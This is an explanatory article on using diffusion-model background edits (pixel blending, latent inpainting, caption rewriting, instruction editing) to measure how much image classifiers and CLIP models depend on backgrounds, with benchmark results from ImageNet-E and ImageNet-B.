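# Diffusion-edited backgrounds as tests of background sensitivity in large pretrained vision models

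## What is background sensitivity, and why test it with generated backgrounds?

Background sensitivity is the change in a vision model's answer about an object when only the object's surroundings change. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrates it with photographs of cows put through a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned the label "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For two photographs of cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow".

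The cows and their poses also differed between those photographs, so the beach is only one possible explanation. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) kept the animal fixed by cutting an insect out of its photograph and pasting it onto other backgrounds. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, labelled the original photograph "insect". It mislabelled the same insect on a background from a different class of photograph, and it still labelled the original background "insect" with the insect removed.

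Since 2023, researchers have built such tests with diffusion models, image generators that can paint a new scene around an object without an obvious seam. Both older and recent large vision models are less accurate on these tests. The background's share of this drop is harder to establish, because a generated picture can differ from the original in other ways too.

### Classifiers, ImageNet and CLIP

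An image classifier takes an image and returns a score for each label on a list. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the highest-scoring label is correct. Most research on backgrounds uses ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Background tests usually measure the accuracy drop, which is top-1 accuracy on the original images minus top-1 accuracy on the edited ones, in percentage points. The drop is a net figure, so it can understate how many answers an edit affects. If an edit turns ten right answers wrong and four wrong answers right, the number of right answers falls by only six, although the edit affected fourteen.

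ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, the standard design of the 2010s. It passes small filters over the image, and each layer combines results from neighbouring positions, so the network combines information from distant parts of the image only in later layers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a language model processes words. Any patch can exchange information with any other from the first layer on. ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size, with 86 million parameters and patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so an image 224 pixels square gives 196 patches. Vision transformers need more data because their design assumes less about how images are laid out. When trained on ImageNet alone, they were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size, but with 14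 to 300 million training images they matched or beat them. In both designs, the training label applies to the whole photograph, so the label "cow" doesn't indicate which pixels show the cow.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which does without the fixed list of labels. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives a position in a shared space. It was trained on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs, moves the embeddings of matching images and texts closer together, and pushes mismatched ones apart.

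The resulting model can do zero-shot classification, which means labelling an image by the class description whose text embedding is closest to the image embedding, without training on the labelled set. The user writes descriptions such as "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a dog", and CLIP compares the image with each. It reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs. Radford and colleagues also found zero-shot CLIP much more robust to changes of dataset than ordinary ImageNet classifiers of equal accuracy. That gave some reason to hope that models trained on this scale would rely less on grass to recognise cows.

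### Why a background becomes a cue

If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a rule that detects grass will find most of the cows. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such a rule a shortcut, meaning one that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. An ordinary test set cannot expose it, because developers usually split one collection at random into training and test sets, so the test cows stand on grass too. As a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were in the other two. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned where the shapes appeared and ignored the shapes themselves.

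Backgrounds carry a good deal of information about the objects in them. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) removed the objects from ImageNet photographs and filled in the holes. Six representative models still identified the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one.

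Using the background to recognize an object is not in itself a mistake, since people do it too. *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects* (Markov and Võ, 2025) describes context as a way for human vision to fill perceptual gaps. *The role of contextual materials in object recognition* reviews early experiments with line drawings, in which people detected a fire hydrant on a street faster and more accurately than a sofa on a street. Critics objected that the participants might have been biased towards the more likely answer. In later experiments, people typed the name of an object after a brief look, and they still did better when the object fit the scene.

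Xiao and colleagues point out that context helps most when the object is blurred or distorted. Relying on context becomes a fault when the object is clearly visible but the model classifies the image by its background. People rarely do this. According to Geirhos and colleagues, people respond faster when an object appears where they expect it, but missing context changes their answers much less than it changes a network's.

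A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a model is defective. Even a model that gave the animal and the pasture exactly the weight its training photographs justify would lose some accuracy when an experimenter broke the link between them, because the pasture was good evidence in unclear pictures. Failures on pictures that a person labels without hesitation are much stronger evidence of a defect.

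How much background sensitivity matters depends on the use. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from camera traps, the fixed cameras that biologists leave in the wild. Its error rate was 19% at the cameras it had learned from and 41% at new ones in the same region with the same species. A biologist who sets up a new camera needs the classifier to work there. When the pictures were cropped to the animals, error still rose from 8% to 20%, so something other than the scenery outside the crop must be involved.

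### Pasted and staged backgrounds

The insect in the opening example comes from ImageNet-9, the standard background test before generators became practical. Xiao and colleagues started with ImageNet photographs that had a bounding box (a rectangle around the object) and merged the narrow classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, insect and vehicle. They used a segmentation algorithm called GrabCut to separate each object from its surroundings. To fill the gap the object left, they tiled the largest strip of the photograph outside the box over it. Then they pasted objects from some photographs onto backgrounds from others.

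ResNet-50 scored 96.2% on the original photographs and 76.3% when the objects were placed on backgrounds from random classes, a drop of about 20 points. The same model scored 82.3% when the new background came from another photograph of the *same* class, so about 14 of those points were lost even without a background from the wrong class.

Xiao and colleagues included this second condition as a control, because the composites in both sets had rough edges and small traces of the old background. They attributed only the remaining 6 points to the misleading background. This gap ranged from 6 to 14 points across the ImageNet-trained models they tested. Of the other 14 points that ResNet-50 lost, some must come from cutting and pasting, and some may come from backgrounds that suit the class but not the particular animal, such as when a lapdog photographed on a sofa is pasted onto a snowfield from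 a photo of a husky.

Later researchers, including Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) in *ImageNet-D*, criticized the composites for deformed and misplaced objects. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, argue that visible artifacts make it unclear what the test measures, since the composites may no longer resemble the photographs the models were trained on. They measured how far each image set was from ImageNet using Fréchet inception distance, a statistical measure of the difference between two sets of images. The distance was 35 for ImageNet-9 and 16 for their own diffusion-edited set, though the two sets do not contain the same objects.

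Real photographs avoid the seams. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid 5,982 people to photograph household objects at home. An app told each worker which of four rooms to use, how to turn the object (50 rotations) and which of three angles to shoot from. Design took three years and collection took another, according to MIT CSAIL's *Object-recognition dataset stumps the world's best vision models*. The team kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs, and often rejected one because the worker didn't have the object and had photographed a picture of it on a screen.

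Accuracy on ObjectNet was 40 to 45 points lower than on the matching ImageNet classes. This drop is hard to attribute to background because room, rotation and viewpoint all vary together, and the objects are different too. Barbu and colleagues tried to separate the causes for one network, and reported gaps of 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. Each gap is the difference between the best and worst settings, ranked separately for each class, and this method produces a gap even where there is no real effect. With about 40 photographs per class and room, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly ten points between the best and worst of four rooms, so the 15 points are a poor estimate of the effect of changing the room. All the scenes are also indoors, which excludes cows and most of the other animals that make up much of ImageNet.

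An easier option is to sort existing photographs by setting, as the CounterAnimal dataset does for animals, but then the photographs from each setting show different individuals in different poses.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. In training, a program adds random noise to real pictures in many small steps until only noise is left, and a neural network learns to predict the noise present at any stage. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes some of the noise the network predicts, until a clean image remains. A written description can steer these steps, so that "a backpack in the wheat field" produces that scene. The same process can fill in a masked part of an existing photograph with content that fits the rest. This is called inpainting, and many background edits rely on some version of it.

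A generator can match lighting and blend edges, which cutting and pasting cannot do, and a new setting takes only one line of text. Zhang and colleagues combined 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, whereas ObjectNet used four rooms. But a generator also adds whatever its training makes likely. In 2020, Xiao and colleagues decided against using learned inpainting to fill the holes in their backgrounds because a model given a flower with a missing piece might well paint an insect there.

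### What an accuracy drop can contain

A background edit is meant to work like a controlled experiment. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, explains the logic with a hiring study in which academics rated identical applications that carried either a man's or a woman's name. Because only the name differed, it had to account for the difference in ratings. When a background is generated, other things may change too. The measured drop in performance can also reflect object damage, generator artifacts and the way the researchers chose the test images, so a test isolates the background's effect only if it controls for all three.

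Object damage is an unintended change to the object's shape, texture or identity. A generator that repaints the area around a beetle may blur its outline or add a leg. If the beetle then looks more like a spider and a classifier labels it "spider", the background did not cause the error. Researchers can control for object damage by copying the original pixels back using an object mask, a map of which pixels belong to the object, or by asking people whether they still recognise the object.

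Generator artifacts are unintended traces that the generator leaves in an image, and they may be invisible. The natural check is a round-trip control, which passes an image through the generator without requesting a change. Li and colleagues ran one and judged the drop in performance negligible compared with the effect of their edits. That is reasonable for ResNet-50, whose performance fell 2 points after the round trip and 13 after an edit that made the background more complex. For zero-shot CLIP, the drops were 5 and 15 points, so the processing alone could account for almost a third of the drop after the edit.

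The choice of test images can matter more than either. Zhang and colleagues generated a large pool of images of objects on varied backgrounds, and a large CLIP model labelled 96% of them correctly, compared with 75% of ImageNet photographs. They then kept only the images that four chosen models all got wrong, a procedure known as hard-example mining, and had people check that the objects were still recognisable. A smaller CLIP model that was not used in the selection labelled 21% of the remaining background images correctly. That score is a fair measure of how hard those images are, but not of how often a new background causes an error.

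## How can a generator change the background and keep the object?

*Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a background change as an edit that modifies the background "while precisely preserving the subjects in the foreground". Few methods meet that definition literally. Some methods copy the object's original pixels into the new picture. Others give the generator an image or a description of the object and have it redraw the object, which can damage the object in ways that copying avoids.

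### Blending in pixel space

Li and colleagues built a method for ImageNet-E that works directly on pixels. It needs a photograph $x$ and an object mask $M$, which is 1 on the object's pixels and 0 elsewhere. Li and colleagues took their masks from ImageNet-S, a set of ImageNet photographs with annotated outlines, and used 4,352 photographs of animals.

The edit begins by adding noise to the photograph. At step $t$ the noisy version is

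$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as $t$ grows, so the noise gradually takes over. Li and colleagues start from step 50, which leaves enough of the photograph for the new background to resemble the old one. The program then counts down to step 1 and does four things at each step:

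1. It estimates the clean image. The diffusion network predicts the noise $\epsilon_\theta$ in the current picture, and solving the equation above for $x$ gives $\hat{x}_0 = (x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$.
2. It computes a complexity score $L_c(\hat{x}_0)$ and the score's gradient, which is the direction of pixel changes that raises the score fastest.
3. It takes a denoising step, shifted along that gradient. The network supplies a mean $\mu_\theta$ and a covariance $\Sigma_\theta$ for the next, slightly cleaner picture, and the program draws $x^b_{t-1}$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_\theta + \lambda\,\Sigma_\theta \nabla L_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_\theta$.
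4. It pastes the object back. The program adds a matching amount of noise to the original photograph to get $x^o$, and combines the two pictures as $x_{t-1} = M \odot x^o + (1-M) \odot x^b_{t-1}$, where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

The complexity score is the summed amplitude of the image's Fourier transform, $L_c = \sum |\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{F}(x))|$. A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves, from broad shading to fine ripples, and the amplitudes are the strengths of those waves. A bed of pebbles needs many more strong waves than a clear sky. A more common measure of texture, the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, counts how often pairs of grey levels occur side by side. It is not differentiable, so Li and colleagues used it only afterwards, to check that the backgrounds meant to be complex were more complex. They also tried summing only the high-frequency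 amplitudes, but this tended to fill the background with noise.

$\lambda$ sets the direction and strength of the push. The background becomes busier at $\lambda = 20$ and plainer at $\lambda = -20$. At $\lambda = 0$ there is no push, which gives the round-trip control. If the paste in the fourth operation stays on, as it does in their algorithm, this control measures only the traces that the generator leaves in the background.

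Pasting the object at every step, rather than once at the end, lets the network fit the background to it. The network receives a picture that already contains the object at the right level of noise, so it can match the edges and the light. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on a related task, shrinking or enlarging the object. The Fréchet inception distance from real photographs fell from 51 with a single paste to 33 with pasting at every step.

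An adversarial variant replaces the complexity score with a classifier's cross-entropy loss, which is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient then steers the picture towards classification errors. Because the program still pastes the original object back, the attack can only work by changing the background. These backgrounds are designed to be a worst case, so a model's accuracy on them does not show how accurate it would be after an ordinary change of scene.

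Inside the mask, the finished picture is the original photograph, possibly with a little noise. In the published pseudocode, the object pasted at the last step still carries the noise of step 1. The formula in the main text implies one step less, which would leave no noise. Even if the pseudocode is right, the leftover noise in a common schedule is about one grey level out of 255, too little to see.

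Only the part of the image inside the mask is guaranteed to stay the same. If the outline cuts off a beetle's antenna, the generator can paint over the antenna, and if the outline includes a blade of grass, the grass stays. The animal's shadow usually lies outside the outline, so it can change too.

The method gives little choice of background. A complexity score can't specify a particular scene, such as a beach, and a partly noised pasture tends to turn back into a pasture. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in one of their image sets by taking backgrounds from other ImageNet photographs, but that limits the choice to scenes someone has already photographed.

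### Inpainting in latent space

In *ObjectCompose*, Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) used the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion so they could choose backgrounds by describing them. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ first compresses the image $x$ into a latent $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, a much smaller grid of numbers. The diffusion process runs on the latent, which takes far less computation than running it on pixels, and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns the result back into pixels. In the standard versions of Stable Diffusion, the encoder reduces each block of 8 by 8 pixels, which holds 192 colour values, to four numbers.

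Malik and colleagues' pipeline needs no human input for each picture. FastSAM, a segmentation model and faster relative of the Segment Anything Model, takes the photograph and the class name and returns a mask of the object. BLIP-2, a captioning model, describes the scene, and the researcher can keep this caption or replace it with another prompt, such as one asking for a vivid red background. A version of Stable Diffusion trained for inpainting then takes the encoded photograph, the mask and the text, starts from pure noise, and produces a new latent in 20 denoising steps. With the same mask and caption, different starting noise gives a different background, so one photograph can yield many test images.

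The text acts through classifier-free guidance. At every step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the text and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{without}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}})$$

With $s = 0$ the text has no effect, and with $s = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary prediction with text. Malik and colleagues set $s$ to 7.5, which moves the picture much further towards the description than the ordinary prediction would.

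The automatic mask is the weakest part of the pipeline. FastSAM did not outline every object well, so Malik and colleagues kept only the 5,505 of about 15,000 photographs that had an accurate mask and a clear separation between object and background. When the prompt contained only the class name, the generator sometimes extended small objects into the area it was supposed to fill. Fuller captions helped, and so did enlarging the mask by a few pixels. The larger mask also made objects easier to see against busy textures, but it leaves a thin strip of the old background around each object.

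None of these steps copies the object's pixels. The encoder compresses the cow along with everything else and the decoder rebuilds it, so $\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x))$ is close to $x$ but not identical. Fine texture and small lettering are the most likely to change. The inpainting model has learned to reproduce the region it should keep, but there is no guarantee that it will. Malik and colleagues describe no later step that restores the original pixels.

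Such a step would be simple. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *InverFill*, include it in their definition of inpainting. With $M$ equal to 1 on the object, the final picture is

$$x' = M \odot x + (1-M) \odot \mathcal{D}(z_0)$$

where $z_0$ is the finished latent. This makes the object pixel-identical inside the mask. The price may be a faint seam, because the generator fitted the background to its own version of the object and not to the original.

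Vu and colleagues also describe a different remedy, which applies ImageNet-E's repeated pasting to the latent. At each step, the program overwrites the object's part of the latent with a copy of the original latent noised to the same level. This preserves the object better than inpainting alone, but doesn't guarantee that it stays exactly the same. The mask has to shrink to the coarse latent grid, where a single cell on the outline can cover both fur and grass, and the whole picture still goes through the decoder.

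Vu and colleagues found that latent blending works badly in fast generators that need only a few denoising steps. Each step changes the picture so much that there is little chance to reconcile the new content with the old. They trained an extra network to compute a starting noise from the part of the picture that stays, so that the first step moves the picture in roughly the right direction. A researcher who switches to a faster generator to save time may therefore get test images with cruder joins between the object and the new background.

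*Couple to Control* (Jia, Shen and Wang, 2026) also works on the starting noise, but for a whole batch of pictures at once. It splits the noise into a part tied to the object, which can be the same in every picture, and a part that varies. If the varying parts are negatively correlated, the pictures differ more than they would by chance. For $k$ pictures, the most negative correlation that every pair can share is $-1/(k-1)$. Each picture's noise, taken alone, is still ordinary Gaussian noise, so the generator receives the kind of input it was trained on. The resulting backgrounds are varied and look natural, but the user sets how faithfully the object is preserved and trades that off against other qualities.

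Malik and colleagues also made an adversarial version. It runs the denoising normally until four steps remain. It then finishes the image, passes it to a ResNet-50 and measures the cross-entropy loss. An optimiser adjusts the latent and the text embedding to increase that loss, and the program repeats this 30 times. Adversarial attacks usually limit how much any pixel can change, but this one does not.

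Malik and colleagues rely on the mask to protect the object here too, but their published algorithm does not confine the adjustments to the background part of the latent or paste the object back. If ResNet-50 fails on one of these pictures, a change to the object may have contributed. The adversarial variant of ImageNet-E does paste the object back, which largely rules out that explanation.

### Rewriting the caption

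*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) edits photographs without a mask. It changes a photograph's caption, then generates a picture that matches the new caption while keeping as much of the original as possible.

BLIP-2 writes the caption, for example "a hockey puck sitting on top of a wooden table". A language model, LLaMA-7B, which Prabhu and colleagues fine-tuned on about 600 sample edits by GPT-3.5, then rewrites one aspect of it. The rewrite can move the puck to a busy hockey arena or add a thunderstorm. It can also change the subject, another object, an adjective or the type of picture, such as from a photograph to a painting. Only the background edits, about 40% of the rewritten captions, directly test background sensitivity, so an average over all LANCE images also measures sensitivity to other changes. A filter removes rewrites whose new wording is too close in meaning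 to the class name, because these might change the correct label.

The harder part is to make the generator reproduce a real photograph, which it did not create. LANCE uses Stable Diffusion with a deterministic sampler, DDIM. At each step the sampler estimates the clean latent $\hat{z}_0$ and then adds back a smaller amount of the same predicted noise:

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat{z}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat\epsilon$$

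Because the step involves no randomness, the program can run it backwards, from the encoded photograph to noise that should regenerate it. The reversal is only approximate because it assumes that the predicted noise hardly changes between neighbouring steps. Vu and colleagues note that this assumption works only when there are many steps. Strong text guidance then magnifies the errors, and the regenerated picture drifts away from the photograph.

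Null-text inversion corrects the drift. Guidance compares a prediction with text to one without, and the prediction without text uses an embedding of an empty caption, written $\varnothing$. The method leaves the generator alone and tunes this empty embedding separately at each step $k$:

$$\min_{\varnothing_k} \left\| z_{k-1} - S_{k-1}(\hat{z}_k, \varnothing_k, c) \right\|^2$$

Here $z_{k-1}$ is the latent recorded as the photograph is turned into noise, $c$ is the original caption, and $S_{k-1}$ is one sampling step from the current latent $\hat{z}_k$. The tuning keeps the sampled latents close to the recorded ones. Sampling with the original caption produces a near-copy of the photograph, which Prabhu and colleagues use as their round-trip control.

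The edit uses prompt-to-prompt, a technique that generates the picture again with the new caption but reuses some of the attention maps from the original. A cross-attention map records how strongly each word affects each part of the picture. A self-attention map records how strongly the parts of the picture affect one another, so it carries much of the layout. LANCE reuses the cross-attention maps for 80% of the steps and tries six settings for the self-attention maps, from 40% to 90%.

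This last setting largely determines how much of the photograph survives. A high value preserves the layout but resists big changes. According to Prabhu and colleagues, larger edits, such as a new background or new weather, need a low value. The edits that a background test needs therefore constrain the object least. To choose among the six versions, the program compares the directions in which the picture and the caption moved in CLIP's embedding space, and rejects pictures where the two disagree. This checks whether the requested change appeared, but doesn't check the object separately.

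LANCE's generator redraws the whole picture, so no pixel is guaranteed to stay the same. Prabhu and colleagues asked 15 people to rate a sample of 50 edits. Background changes scored lowest of the five edit types for whether the edit had succeeded, at 3.3 out of 5, because the change sometimes appeared in the wrong part of the picture. Malik and colleagues object that LANCE often changes the whole scene, including the object, which makes it a poor tool for isolating the background.

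### Editing by instruction

The newest editors take a photograph and a sentence and return an edited photograph, without anyone having to outline the object. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) used one of these editors, Emu2, to build a benchmark called COVAR. They chose 33 ImageNet classes with 50 photographs each, and used GPT-4o to write prompts for 20 settings, such as a beach, a railway track and a kitchen. Emu2 put the object from each photograph in all 20 settings, which gave 33,000 pictures.

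The editor doesn't need a mask from the user because it has learned from examples which parts of a picture to leave unchanged. Each training example contains a picture, an instruction and an edited picture. According to Zang and colleagues, developers make the examples for background changes by segmenting the subject, inverting the mask so that it covers everything else, and inpainting that area. A model trained on these examples learns to imitate masked inpainting. If the inpainting altered the subject slightly, the model also learns from those alterations.

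Training can also penalise differences between the model's output and the target picture. Zang and colleagues give a typical formula, which adds the average pixel difference to LPIPS, a measure of how differently an image network responds to the two pictures. This penalty makes large unwanted changes rarer across the training set but, unlike pasting, does not rule them out in any particular picture.

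Image editing models have improved since Emu2. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) used FLUX.1 Kontext Max and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*. They name Qwen-Image-Edit as another model of the same generation, and say these models keep changes more local and preserve structure better than older tools.

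The edits were meant to test whether models explain their answers truthfully, so most of them changed details rather than backgrounds. In one example, a doctor's stethoscope becomes a pair of red headphones. A positive prompt describes the change and says what to leave alone, and a negative prompt lists what should not appear. Similar prompts could ask for a new background and an unchanged object, but the generator might not comply. Even if it did, it would not reproduce the object's original pixels, because FLUX.1 Kontext works in a latent space.

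When Ding and colleagues replaced FLUX with Gemini as the editor, the tested model's average score changed by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is mild evidence that the results don't depend on the peculiarities of one editor, though the two editors could share a flaw. Ding and colleagues still regard unintended changes as a limitation, and suggest guiding the edits with masks and using LPIPS to measure the similarity between the original and edited pictures. For a background test, that comparison would have to cover only the object, since the background is supposed to change.

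Pasting the original object back is harder after editing with an instruction-following model than after inpainting, because the model may shift the swan, resize it or turn its head to suit the new scene. The original pixels would then no longer line up with the edited swan, and pasting them would leave parts of two swans in the picture. A researcher can paste only after checking that the object has stayed in place.

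### Generating the whole picture

A researcher can also generate the object and the background together from text, without starting from a photograph, as Zhang and colleagues did for ImageNet-D. The new scene does not have to fit an existing object, so this method gives the widest choice of backgrounds and can produce combinations that nobody has photographed.

When a generator draws the whole image from a text prompt, only the class name stays the same from one background to the next. A backpack generated in a wheat field and one generated in a library are different backpacks, perhaps at different angles and sizes. Starting from the same noise does not solve this, because changing one word of a prompt can change the whole picture dramatically, as Prabhu and colleagues point out. A researcher can compare average accuracy across backgrounds, but cannot observe how a model's prediction changes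 when the same object is placed on a different background. The correct label is also less reliable than it is for an edited photograph of a real object, because it depends on the generator having drawn what the prompt requested.

The methods trade choice of background against certainty about the object:

| Method | Example | Mask | Control over the background | Guarantee for the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
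| Blending in pixel space | Li and colleagues | Annotated outline | Simpler or busier texture, a background from another photograph, or an attack on a classifier | Original pixels inside the mask, with at most a trace of noise |
| Latent inpainting | Malik and colleagues | Automatic, slightly enlarged | Any text prompt, or an attack on a classifier | No exact pixels; the generator is trained to reproduce the object |
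| Latent inpainting with a final paste | Vu and colleagues | Required | Any text prompt | Original pixels inside the mask, possibly with a seam |
| Caption rewriting | Prabhu and colleagues | None | One changed phrase in the caption | No exact pixels; reused attention maps preserve the rough layout |
| Editing by instruction | Agarwal and colleagues | None | Any written instruction | No exact pixels; the object may also move or change size |
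| Generation from text | Zhang and colleagues | None | Any text prompt | Only the class name stays the same |

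## How far does accuracy fall when real photographs get new backgrounds?

On the two main benchmarks of edited photographs, an ordinary background edit lowers accuracy by about 2 to 20 points, and an adversarial edit lowers it by as much as 76. Differences between models explain only part of that range. The same kind of edit lowered one CLIP model's accuracy by 15 points on one set of photographs and by only 3 on another.

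### ImageNet-E

Li and colleagues edited 4,352 photographs with their pixel-blending method, which keeps the object's original pixels. The photographs cover 373 ImageNet classes, nearly all of them animals. They chose mostly animals because animals usually appear in nature without much clutter around them, and because the generator drew people badly. The unedited photographs are fairly easy to classify. ResNet-50 labels 92.7% of them correctly, compared with about 77% of ImageNet's validation photographs.

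Each photograph has eleven edited versions, six of which change the animal's size, position or direction. The other five are the round-trip control and four background edits: a plainer background (λ = −20), a busier one (λ = 20), one from another ImageNet photograph picked at random, and an adversarial one. Li and colleagues steered the adversarial backgrounds with a classifier that was released with the diffusion model and is not among the networks they tested. Any harm to the tested networks therefore transferred from an attack on a different model.

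The table gives accuracy on the original photographs and the accuracy drop for four networks. ConvNeXt-B is a convolutional network from 2022 that borrows design choices from vision transformers. "Supervised" means trained on labelled images.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Plainer | Busier | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.69 | 7.30 | 13.35 | 13.34 | 29.92 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 95.38 | 5.32 | 8.43 | 10.98 | 26.60 |
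| ConvNeXt-B | 96.42 | 3.75 | 4.86 | 6.04 | 16.49 |
| Zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 | 80.01 | 11.56 | 15.28 | 20.09 | 36.14 |

CLIP lost the most percentage points of accuracy in every column. With a busier background, its drop was nearly twice that of the supervised transformer, which has the same architecture. But ResNet-50 had a larger proportional increase in errors. Its error rate nearly tripled, from 7% to 21%, while CLIP's less than doubled, from 20% to 35%. Percentage points are the better measure for someone who wants to know how many more photographs a model will mislabel.

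Across all 16 networks in the main comparison, accuracy fell by an average of 9.15 points with the busier backgrounds. The paper's text gives 9.23, a trivial difference. A more misleading error is the 10.20-point drop it reports for Swin-S, another vision transformer, at λ = 20. Swin-S lost 7.33 points at that setting, and 10.20 is its average loss over ten edits, which include shrinking, moving and rotating the animal.

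Some of those other edits lower accuracy more than a new background does. ResNet-50 lost 21 points when the animal shrank to 5% of the picture, and 26 when the shrunken animal also moved to a random position. Object size is therefore likely to affect the results of background tests too.

Accuracy fell unevenly across classes. ResNet-50's accuracy on black widow spiders dropped by 47 points. Li and colleagues observed that accuracy fell most for animals with tentacles or similar thin parts and simple original backgrounds, and less for squirrel monkeys, whose photographs are already cluttered. Thin legs cover few pixels, so they are easy to lose against a busy texture, and an outline can miss part of them. Some errors point directly to the background. For example, ResNet-50 changed its label for a night snake to "spider web" after the scene around it became more complex.

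Li and colleagues also tried four strong patterns as backgrounds. ResNet-50's accuracy fell 28 points with checks, 30 with stripes, 28 with a Chinese eight-trigram diagram and 36 with leopard fur. A version of ResNet-50 trained on artificially restyled images classified a goldfish on the diagram as a dishwasher, perhaps because the pattern resembled stacked dishes. The leopard result is ambiguous because "leopard" is itself an ImageNet class, so the label "leopard" describes something that is partly in the picture.

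Testing only animals does not seem to have inflated the drops. In a wider check on 10,919 photographs from 919 classes, editing the background lowered accuracy by 16.5 points for ResNet-50, 11.1 for the supervised ViT-B and 7.6 for ConvNeXt-B. Each drop is about 3 points larger than the λ = 20 result for animals. But the wider set includes the classes that Li and colleagues had left out, some for poor image quality, so worse edits may explain some of the increase.

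### Why plainer backgrounds also lower accuracy

Li and colleagues expected objects to be easier to recognise against plain backgrounds than against busy ones. This was true for all 16 networks, but all 16 were also less accurate on the plainer backgrounds than on the original photographs. Accuracy fell by an average of 6.5 points on the plainer backgrounds, about 70% of the drop on the busier ones. Most of the loss therefore occurs whether the background texture is made plainer or busier.

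The high starting accuracy can't explain the losses. ResNet-50 had only 7 points left to gain, but CLIP mislabelled 20% of the originals, so it could have gained up to 20 points and instead lost 11.6. The processing alone explains some of each network's loss, but less than half.

Lost information is one likely cause of the rest of the drop. Bersch and colleagues showed that the background helps to identify an animal. If the generator smooths a coral reef into blue haze, it removes evidence about which fish is in the photograph. A busier background may remove the same evidence and also add a distraction, which would explain why the two drops are similar in size but the drop with the busier background is larger.

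The mask is another possible cause. A generator pushed towards simplicity may erase a part of the animal that the mask missed, or the twig a bird is gripping. The smoothed scenes could also look unusual to a network trained on ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues found that two standard scores for detecting unusual images barely separated their edited pictures from ImageNet, which suggests that any difference is not large but does not rule out a subtle one.

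If the drop in accuracy comes mainly from lost information, it should be largest for animals that look alike but live in different places, and small for an animal as distinctive as a zebra. If it comes from the mask, it should be concentrated in animals with thin parts. The black widow result fits the second prediction, though one class is weak evidence.

### ImageNet-B and the filter behind it

Malik and colleagues built their benchmark, ImageNet-B, by latent inpainting. They began with about 30,000 ImageNet validation photographs that an ensemble of seven classifiers reliably labelled correctly. They then removed photographs with poor masks or an unclear boundary, such as a mountain tent with a mountain behind it, which left 5,505 photographs in 582 classes. For the slower experiments they used a subset of 1,000, two from each of 500 classes.

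Malik and colleagues filtered the photographs with the same seven supervised classifiers that they later tested. The filter favours easy photographs, on which a network can withstand a good deal of change before its answer flips, and this makes the measured drop smaller. But the filter also leaves almost no wrong answers for an edit to correct, so nearly every flip counts as a loss, which makes the drop larger. CLIP was not part of the filter and got 77% of the originals right, so its answers could flip from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. The supervised and CLIP drops on these photographs are therefore not quite comparable.

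The mildest edit considered here uses an automatic caption of the original photograph as its prompt. The colour prompts specify a vivid red, green, blue or multicoloured background, and the texture prompts specify various patterns. The adversarial version targets ResNet-50. Another set of prompts contained only the class name and raised CLIP's accuracy, a result that reflects the generator more than the effect of backgrounds.

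The table gives the average drop on the 1,000-photograph subset for seven supervised classifiers, seven CLIP models and seven EVA-CLIP models, a later family whose training was designed to be more stable at large scale.

| | Supervised | CLIP | EVA-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy (%) | 97.71 | 77.43 | 91.74 |
| Drop, caption | 6.63 | 5.94 | 7.77 |
| Drop, colour | 14.34 | 18.29 | 11.19 |
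| Drop, texture | 16.16 | 18.55 | 11.64 |
| Drop, adversarial | 76.06 | 44.56 | 27.55 |

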